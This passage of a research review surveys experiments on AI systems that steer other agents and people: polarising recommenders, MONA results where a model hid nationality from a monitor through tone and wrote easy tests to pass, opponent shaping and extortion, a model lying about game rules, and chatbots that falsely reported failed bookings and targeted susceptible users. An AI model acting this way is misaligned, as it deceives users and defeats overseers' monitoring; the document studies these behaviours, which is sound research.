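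Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds. Context swapping reduced drift while it slowed the recommenders' learning, but later increased drift. Training on varied copies eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Accurate recommenders show readers the same topics more often, which strengthens the readers' interest in those topics. The recommenders also returned to the same copies at regular intervals, so swapping weakened the incentive but did not remove it.

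Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective slowed the drift without much loss of accuracy. It changed only the score that determines which recommenders to copy. This suggests that the selection step caused part of the drift.

### Simulated users who become more extreme

Later studies examined reinforcement learning, which can reward a recommender directly for the long-term effects of its choices. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that shows each user 30 political articles in turn, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources, and is rewarded for each click. In one case, the user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises users' probability of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

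Kasirzadeh and Evans trained one recommender on five types of user and evaluated it over 10,000 episodes with each type. With left-wing users, it spent much of the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not polarise, it followed their initial preferences.

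A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. For the user who starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. Raising the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75% for the last fifteen articles would gain about 5.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. They inferred that their recommender did this from the pattern of its recommendations, and did not retrain it with that effect removed. The inference is still fairly strong, because the recommender treated left-wing and right-wing users in opposite ways and used the same strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

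A simple rule earned similar rewards by recommending articles at random for the first third of the episode and then sticking with the source that had done best. The learned recommender nevertheless kept learning the polarising strategy when it was retrained. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because a deep network might have settled on a harmless strategy even if a more rewarding one existed. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about the deep networks that companies use. They also describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified.

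### Short and long horizons compared

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared myopic and long-horizon training on the same simulated users. The study represented preferences as directions on a circle and started all users near 130°. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are around 80° or 270°. This allows higher engagement, which creates an incentive for the recommender to shift preferences toward those angles.

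To judge the resulting shifts, Carroll and colleagues valued the items users chose according to three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they began with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
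|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement, but its users chose items that would have been worth nothing to them under their original preferences. Myopic training also shifted users' preferences in this direction, but less strongly.

Carroll and colleagues then gave the long-horizon recommender a penalty for moving users far from the two baselines. Engagement fell by about 30%, but the recommender's scores on both baselines rose sharply. The penalty also worked when they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from records of past interactions. This matters because a company can't observe its users' true preferences directly.

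A penalty of this kind gives the recommender an incentive to keep people near the baselines, whereas hiding an incentive only removes the reason to change them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Carroll and colleagues likewise do not want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. They say they chose a simulation in which a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users, so the size of the shifts can't be used to estimate those on real platforms.

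### Myopic training of language models

Since 2025, researchers have tested myopic training on language models. *MONA* trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, by rewarding each action for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. It compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the same rewards but also credited early actions with the rewards that came later.

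In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

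The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationality on each application and leaving everything else the same, which made the model's performance drop sharply. The same change made little difference to the model trained with MONA, which had scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training led it to write correct but overly easy tests and then poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

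In both tasks, the model's first action influences its own next one, much as the agent in the prisoner's dilemma affects its next round. A variation on the loan task comes closer to testing influence on another agent. The researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The model that wrote the summaries again learned to convey nationality through tone, which changed the frozen model's decisions. Its training was still myopic, but the approval now depended on how the frozen model responded. To avoid this problem, overseers have to judge whether an action seems sensible without seeing its results.

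A third environment is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but can score twice if it first blocks a camera with another box. The agent became more likely to block the camera as its planning horizon grew. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the original data and found that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with the agent cheating 91.5% of the time, compared with 0% under MONA.

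Heath also replaced the perfect overseer in this environment with one that had to learn what to approve. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, whereas the original ones lasted about a million, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so these runs don't show that a learned overseer is safe.

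Myopic training can't prevent influence that is rewarded within a single step. *MONA* gives the example of flattery, which can win a user's approval immediately. A performative forecast can also be rewarded immediately. The petrol website's calming forecast of 0% lowers its own loss, so a system that maximised only its immediate reward would still publish it. The unit tests do not cover this case, because in them the benefit of influence always comes a round later.

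Requiring an overseer to understand the purpose of each action may also rule out good plans that people don't understand. For this reason, the MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks it described as limited. Some developers want their agents to plan further ahead, and *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated purchasing desk to work towards this.

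### From small learners to large models

The learners in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests had only one or two adjustable numbers, so they could not search among possible forecasts or detect that people had started reading their forecasts. A training method could therefore pass both tests and still produce a large model that influences people, either because the model searches for high-scoring forecasts or because it generalises badly from historical data.

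Failing the tests also doesn't reliably predict that a training method would make a large model seek influence. Krueger and colleagues made the rewarded behaviour as easy to find as possible, whereas a large model might have to discover which of many possible outputs would change people's behaviour in a useful way. Repeatedly copying the best of a thousand tiny learners also selects for influence much more strongly than choosing once among a few versions of a large model.

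Large models also have habits from earlier training, which can affect the strategies they find. In one loan experiment, the MONA researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model still didn't mention it and kept conveying it through tone. The researchers think that the model already tended to avoid the subject, and that this shaped what it tried during training. A learner that starts from a random number has no such habits, so it can't show which form of influence a language model would probably find first.

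## Experiments with agents that shape other learning agents

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns q(12 − q − r), which is highest when q = (12 − r)/2. If each firm takes the other's output as given, each ends up selling 4 units at a price of 4 and earning 16.

Now suppose one firm, the leader, commits to its output first. It forecasts that the follower will respond to q units by making (12 − q)/2, so it expects to earn q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The follower then makes 3 units, the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

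A firm that makes 4 units may know its rival's reaction as well as the leader does, and may use it to predict that the rival will also make 4, but it then treats the rival's output as fixed. The leader also considers how the follower's output would change with its own, so its choice includes a steering term. An examiner could tell these firms apart by holding the rival's output fixed and letting each firm choose again. The firm that makes 4 would stay at 4, while the leader would cut its output from 6 to 4.5 and earn 20.25, because making 6 was worthwhile only to keep the follower at 3.

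*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) had language models play a game with this kind of profit formula. When prompted to maximise their total profit over many rounds, the models recognised that the game was repeated but changed their output very slowly. When the prompt omitted the game's length, they seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play.

The leader's calculation requires knowing how the follower will react. But many agents learn by trial and error, so their reaction to a rival changes with experience. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what another agent learns. Researchers call the other agent an opponent even when the two share some interests.

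### Steering the opponent's next update

A naive learner adjusts its policy in whatever direction would raise its own reward if the other agents stayed the same. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) proposed a method called LOLA, in which an agent assumes that its opponent is about to make one such adjustment and accounts for its own influence on that adjustment.

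Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' adjustable settings, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. The LOLA agent changes its settings by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are step sizes. A naive learner uses only the part before the plus sign. In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ is how much the LOLA agent gains when its opponent's settings change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how the opponent's next adjustment depends on the LOLA agent's settings. Their product is large when the LOLA agent can push its opponent's learning in a direction that pays.

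Foerster and colleagues contrast LOLA with an earlier method that predicts the opponent's next adjustment and learns the best reply to it. LOLA predicts the same adjustment but also accounts for how its own policy would change that adjustment.

For the two firms, the extra term is δη times the LOLA firm's output, so it always pushes that output up. With η = 0.5 and a naive rival, the LOLA firm settles at 6 units and the rival at 3, the same as the leader and follower. If both firms use LOLA, each settles at 4.8 units and earns about 11.5, whereas two naive learners earn 16 each. Each LOLA firm expands because it expects the other to give way. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since LOLA agents assume they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

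In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same method helps both players. Foerster and colleagues used a version in which each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. An agent that only predicts its opponent's next move and plays the best reply to it will always defect, since defecting loses fewer points whatever the opponent does. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) makes the general point that such agents should not be expected to sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards and punishments.

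Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 points a round, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat gives the opponent a reason to cooperate, because any defection lowers the opponent's score by a point or more in the next round.

LOLA needs its opponent's parameters, either given exactly or estimated from the opponent's behaviour. In a harder game, two players collect coloured coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents given the exact parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents using estimates.

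### Shaping over many updates

LOLA looks only one adjustment ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats each episode of the game as one move in a larger game. After each episode, the opponent learns from it and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next. Training raises M-FOS's total reward over 100 episodes. M-FOS needs no formula for how the opponent learns, though in the simplest games it had access to the opponent's current policy.

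The table gives average points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

A naive learner facing M-FOS does worse than if it always defected, which would limit its loss to 2 points a round. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner becomes cooperative. It then alternates between defecting and a form of extortion, in which the opponent still gains by cooperating but M-FOS takes most of the benefit. The naive learner adjusts too slowly to escape. Even so, the pair's combined score is higher than that of two naive learners, so a higher combined score can hide the naive learner's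 loss.

The last row depends on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues first trained it against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with copies of itself, which led it to a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

Another experiment used the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 points if they crash. Pairs of naive learners averaged about zero. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

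M-FOS's objective has no term for influence. It learns to shape its opponent because its reward covers a period in which the opponent is also learning. Similarly, the outer loops in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests gave agents credit for effects beyond the current round.

### Rewarding influence itself

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid agents directly for changing what others do. Each agent's reward was a weighted sum of its ordinary reward from the game and an influence reward, c:

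c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | a, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

Here a is the action the agent took, aⱼ is agent j's action and sⱼ is what agent j can observe. The first distribution gives the probability of each of agent j's actions after a. The second averages these probabilities over all the actions the agent might have taken instead. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

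Suppose a neighbour turns left with 90% probability after the agent's actual move, but with 50% probability on average over the moves the agent could have made. The influence reward is 0.37. If the neighbour would turn left 90% of the time whatever the agent did, the reward is zero, even though the neighbour is just as easy to predict.

For this measure, Jaques and colleagues ask how the neighbour would have acted at a particular moment, given its current view and memory, if the agent had done something else. They could answer exactly because they had access to the neighbour's network. An ordinary intervention instead estimates an action's average effect.

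"Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests a reward that agents earn by influencing what other agents do. It uses two games about collecting apples. In one, players have to clean a river for apples to grow, and in the other they share a stock of apples that they can exhaust. In both games, selfish play gets a player more apples in the short run but leaves the group worse off. Groups with the influence reward collected more in total than groups without it.

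In one recorded game, an agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple. A neighbour that could not see the apple learned to treat this movement as a sign of food nearby. The first agent's influence reward came from the neighbour's reaction to its movements.

In another experiment, agents could send each other symbols. The agents most influenced by others' messages tended to earn more from the game, with a correlation of 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in the other. Jaques and colleagues infer that the messages were useful, since a listener trained on its own reward can learn to ignore unhelpful ones. They caution that this may not hold in one-off encounters, where a liar has no future influence to lose. They also acknowledge that agents might influence others uncooperatively through their actions. The formula gives the same reward for blocking a neighbour's path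 as for showing it an apple.

Their last experiment comes closest to separating predicting a response from causing it. Each agent had its own network for predicting the others' next actions, and used it to estimate how the others would have responded if it had acted differently. In a control condition, agents trained the same kind of predictor but received no reward based on it. Learning to predict helped somewhat, but groups whose agents also received the influence reward consistently collected more.

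LOLA, M-FOS and the influence reward all make the other agent's response part of what training optimises. These experiments show that an agent can learn to induce responses in another, through behaviour such as tit-for-tat, extortion and signalling, but they can't show how often this would happen in systems that nobody designed to influence others.

### Shaping by language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the M-FOS approach to language models as ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. A prompt gave each player the rules, the payoffs and the outcome of the previous round, and the player answered with a single letter representing its action. Any other answer incurred a penalty.

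Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after each episode to raise its reward for that episode. The shaper updated only after the whole trial, to raise its total reward over all 100 rounds. The shaper's prompt also listed how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial, which could indicate that the naive learner was changing.

The experiments used four standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ. In chicken, each player gets 2 if both swerve and loses 5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both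 hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

Garcia Segura and colleagues added a cooperative prisoner's dilemma, raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation to 6. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
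| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper quickly reduced its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the naive learner cooperating. Finally, it cut its cooperation to almost nothing. By then the naive learner almost always cooperated, though it could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. The pair's joint payoff rose from 2.00 to 4.06, but the naive learner's own payoff fell by nine tenths.

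Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where 90% of naive pairs had settled on hunting hares. It also helped both in the cooperative prisoner's dilemma, but there the researchers had given the shaper a bonus that made cooperation worthwhile. Without the bonus, the shaper's payoff would have been about 3. When the researchers rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the game's equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating and the other player defecting. A shaper rewarded for joint welfare can therefore become easy to exploit.

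Several controls support the main result. Shapers still won when the naive learner began with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of each action. They also won when the researchers reversed the order of the actions in the prompt or presented the payoffs as a table, though the shaper's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 with the table.

Another control tested whether the shaper won because it had more information. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, which looked like shaping, but the players' starting behaviour happened to favour it. When the researchers changed the letters for the opponent's actions, which also changed the starting behaviour, the better-informed player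 got 1.00 and its opponent got 3.00. A shaper facing the same opponent got 2.99.

This control doesn't fully isolate the cause, because the extra counts disappeared at the end of each episode while the shaper's counts lasted for the whole trial. A closer comparison would give an agent the shaper's full memory but reward it only for the current episode. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tuned some of the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent. They tested one small model with two possible moves per game, so the results are limited evidence of how well larger models could shape each other through conversation. The naive learner's weakness could still matter if companies keep training their agents on data from encounters with other agents.

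### Influence from ordinary rewards

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that a language model can learn to mislead another even when its training objective has no term that rewards influence. In their game, two players divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. A round of rock, paper, scissors determines which player values the coins more, and each player sends a message before proposing a split.

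They trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, only on its own payoff against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to win at the larger one's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. It then told the larger model to ask for less, and the larger model accepted. Because its weights were frozen, the larger model could not learn through training to ignore such messages, as Jaques and colleagues' listeners could.

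This is inducement of a single decision, because the larger model did not learn between games. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary training can also lead agents to shape an opponent that adapts. They trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma against many randomly chosen fixed strategies. The networks learned to work out their opponent's strategy during a game and adjust to it while their weights stayed fixed.

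Weis and colleagues then froze one of these networks and trained a new agent against it, rewarding the agent only for its own total payoff. The agent learned extortion, and with one training method it averaged about 1.25 a round, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Its reward covered all 100 rounds, so it included whatever the agent gained from the opponent's adjustments. This gave the agent an incentive to influence its opponent, although the researchers had not told it to do so or given it a model of how the opponent adapts.

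These results are better evidence than LOLA or M-FOS that influence can arise without researchers asking for it. The researchers still chose the conditions that made influence advantageous: an opponent that adapts and a reward that covers enough time for the agent to benefit. General-purpose language models may not behave this way without such training. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) gave language models the history of a repeated game about contributing to a shared fund. More history helped mainly when it contained a clear trend, which suggests that the models were extending a pattern instead of reasoning about how the other players would respond.

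An agent can also learn a way of updating its policy that shapes opponents. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each match, rewarding it for the agent's total payoff over up to 100 matches. About 40% of the training was against naive learners. The resulting rule behaved like opponent shaping and had the highest average score in a tournament against established shaping methods. Once trained, it used only the agent's own experience of the games, whereas several rival methods had access to their opponents' policies or settings. Hiding an agent's internals from other agents may therefore do little to protect it from being shaped.

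### When both agents shape

When Weis and colleagues trained two of their extortioners together, the agents' attempts to extort each other made both more cooperative, though with one of the two training methods some pairs later fell back into mutual defection. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each agent what kind of opponent it faced, the agents ended up defecting. They no longer needed to work out what kind of opponent they faced, so they had less reason to learn to adapt, and an agent can't shape an opponent that doesn't adapt.

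Piche and colleagues tried to train cooperation into language models directly, with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

where the sum runs over earlier times k, A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ discounts distant rounds and β sets the strength of the extra term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, training favours actions that also help the other agent. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the other agent. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad.

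In the coin game, pairs of agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for pairs of greedy agents, which were trained only on their own payoffs. Against a greedy agent, a model trained with Advantage Alignment scored 26.2 points and its opponent 30.0, while a model trained to maximise the joint payoff scored 17.5 and its opponent 50.6. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to score as highly as it could against a frozen Advantage Alignment model, it learned to cooperate.

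The method needs the other agent's rewards during training, and two of eight training runs still produced greedy agents. The successful agents also took somewhat more than an equal share from partners that cooperated unconditionally, averaging 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

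## Experiments on steering people and simulated users

People, like the naive learners in the shaping experiments, adjust their behaviour to the rewards they get. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. They first trained a small neural network, the learner model, to predict a person's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. They then froze it and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, and was rewarded when the learner model behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

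This design uses separate networks to forecast people's choices and to steer them. The learner model's training rewarded only accuracy on recorded choices, so it gave the model no incentive to influence anyone. An auditor who examined this model alone would conclude that it only forecasts. But the adversary needed the learner model for its own training, because training directly on people would have taken far too many games.

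### Steering with a model of the target

In the first task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and sees a smiling face whenever the choice earns a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will give a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can't steer the person by giving one square more rewards than the other. The learner model was trained on the games of 484 people. When the adversary played 157 new people, they chose its target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

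Simulations showed how the adversary did this. It put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one, so those rewards went unclaimed. Some simulated players tried the other square, got nothing, and usually went back to the target. The adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

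Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, and then swapped the targets. The Q-learning adversary got Q-learning to choose the target square 73.4% of the time, while the adversary built for people managed only 55.2%. Against the learner model of people, the adversary built for people managed 76.4% and the Q-learning adversary 58.1%. Each adversary lost most of its influence on a target it wasn't trained for, which is strong evidence that the steering relied on a forecast of how that kind of target learns.

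In the second task, people press a key when they see a common symbol and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in 35 of the 350 trials. The adversary's goal was to cause mistakes, and it could choose only when the rare symbols appeared. It put more of them late in the task, when people made more errors. The 139 people who faced this order averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order. The researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, which may have removed some of the people the adversary affected most.

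This adversary never received anyone's responses. It used forecasts of people in training but made no forecast of the person doing the task. An examiner who looked only at the finished system would find a fixed rule for ordering symbols, even though that rule was selected during training for its effect on people.

The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee returns any share of it. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The learner model's data came from 232 people whose trustee had repaid them at random. Because the repayments were random, the researchers could tell that larger repayments caused people to invest more in the next round, rather than merely accompanying larger investments.

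One adversary, which played 209 people, tried to maximise its own earnings. It repaid generously at first to gain the investor's trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another adversary, which played 155 people, tried to make the two players' total earnings equal. If the investor sends 10 units, for example, the trustee receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both players with 20. This adversary significantly reduced the gap in earnings. It also began with generous repayments, so an investor could not reliably tell from the early rounds which kind of trustee they faced.

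Some people are easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to choices in the first two tasks and studied where a player's preference would settle if rewards stopped. In the task with two squares, adversarial rewards shifted this settling point from a preference for one square to a preference for the other. Players' initial preferences correlated with their susceptibility at −0.60, and the 36% who resisted had begun close to indifferent.

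George and colleagues propose an audit that fits such a network to each user's activity log and flags preferences outside the normal range. This could show that a reward schedule had changed someone's behaviour. However, it would not establish that anyone had chosen the schedule for that effect, because a badly designed loyalty scheme might cause the same change by accident.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) applied versions of the choice and investment tasks to four language models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that some were easier to manipulate than others.

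### Persuasion with and without a model of the listener

A language model has not usually trained against a model of the person it is talking to. If it changes someone's mind, it may have worked out what that person believes and wants, or it may have used arguments that work on most people. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, designed a game called MindGames to distinguish between these explanations. Theory of mind is the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires. Planning theory of mind is the ability to use that understanding to decide how to change someone's beliefs and, through them, their behaviour.

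A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The target will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two specific facts out of the four it is missing, but will choose a different proposal if it learns all four. The persuader can't lie, so it has to select which facts to disclose.

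In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values and could win with a single message, while in the hidden condition it has to ask the target for this information. The target is a program that always chooses the proposal best fitting its values and information. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers anything, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

In about 400 games, 124 people succeeded 29% of the time in the hidden condition and 22% in the revealed condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, succeeded 78% of the time when it could see the target's knowledge and values. In the hidden condition, it did significantly worse than people and no better than the 10% the researchers allowed for chance. In about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and valued, while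 no language model did so in more than 23%.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, and then replaced the program that played the target with people. In one version, these people were assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing according to them. In another, they kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

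| Target | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

When o3 had to find out what its target knew and wanted, it failed to persuade the program but persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders in the same condition. It rarely asked people what they knew or wanted, averaging 0.4 such questions per game when the targets had assigned values and 0.6 when they had their own. It mostly gave them information, disclosing about twice as many facts as human persuaders did.

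To see whether the disclosed facts explained why human targets were persuaded, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned values, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. Something other than the carefully selected facts must have persuaded most of the human targets.

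People may have been persuaded without trickery. When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its original choice, while people may have been willing to do the persuader a favour. People also volunteered what they cared about, so the persuader had less need to ask questions. In the games with assigned values, people's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better.

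A system can therefore change someone's behaviour without predicting how that particular person would react. The researchers told o3 to win its target over, so it was presumably trying to cause a response whether or not it predicted one. It may have relied on a general expectation that people respond to plenty of relevant information, as an advertiser does when buying a billboard. An examiner who finds that a system influences people still has to test separately whether it models each of them.

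One such test would be to give the persuader another person's profile in the revealed condition, much as Dezfouli and colleagues set each adversary against the wrong target. If the persuader's success fell sharply, it must have been using the profile. Comparing the two conditions gives weaker evidence. In games that used people's own values, o3 did much better when it could see them, but this result comes from 18 revealed games and is no longer statistically significant if the researchers relax their rules for excluding games.

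The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games with assigned values and 224 of 422 with people's own values because the target's first choice did not match the values on record. They note that o3 might have failed against the program because of poor planning or memory, not because it lacks a model of other minds. Both OpenAI models are now old, so their failure to ask questions is weak evidence of what current models would do.

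*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly measures how readily a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much participants' beliefs and behaviour change. Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study had 10,101 participants and found that a model's tendency to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it manipulates. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to estimate influence.

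### Training on users' reactions

The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments had an explicit goal of steering people, and o3 was instructed to persuade. Training a chatbot to earn good ratings can reward it for influencing its raters even if the company gives it no such goal or instructions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training.

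In each round of training, the chatbot held a set of conversations, each only one or two exchanges long, and another language model rated them as the user would. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and fewer like those in the worst-rated sixteenth.

In the first of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drinking or gambling, and some rated it highly for encouraging them. In the second, users asked a chatbot whether to try something risky, and their later ratings depended on what they had decided to do. In the third, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. In the fourth, a chatbot answered political questions.

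The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It encouraged addictions, omitted the drawbacks of risky choices, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions. In the risky-choice setting, it made users considerably more likely to take the harmful action, because users who took it later gave better ratings. Of the four settings, this is the clearest example of the chatbot changing what users did, although their actions were simulated too.

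### Picking out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues call users gameable if a chatbot can get good ratings from them by harmful means. In the therapy setting, they varied the share of gameable users and gave the chatbot a short description of each user. Gameable users had traits such as being easily convinced by the therapist, while the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately.

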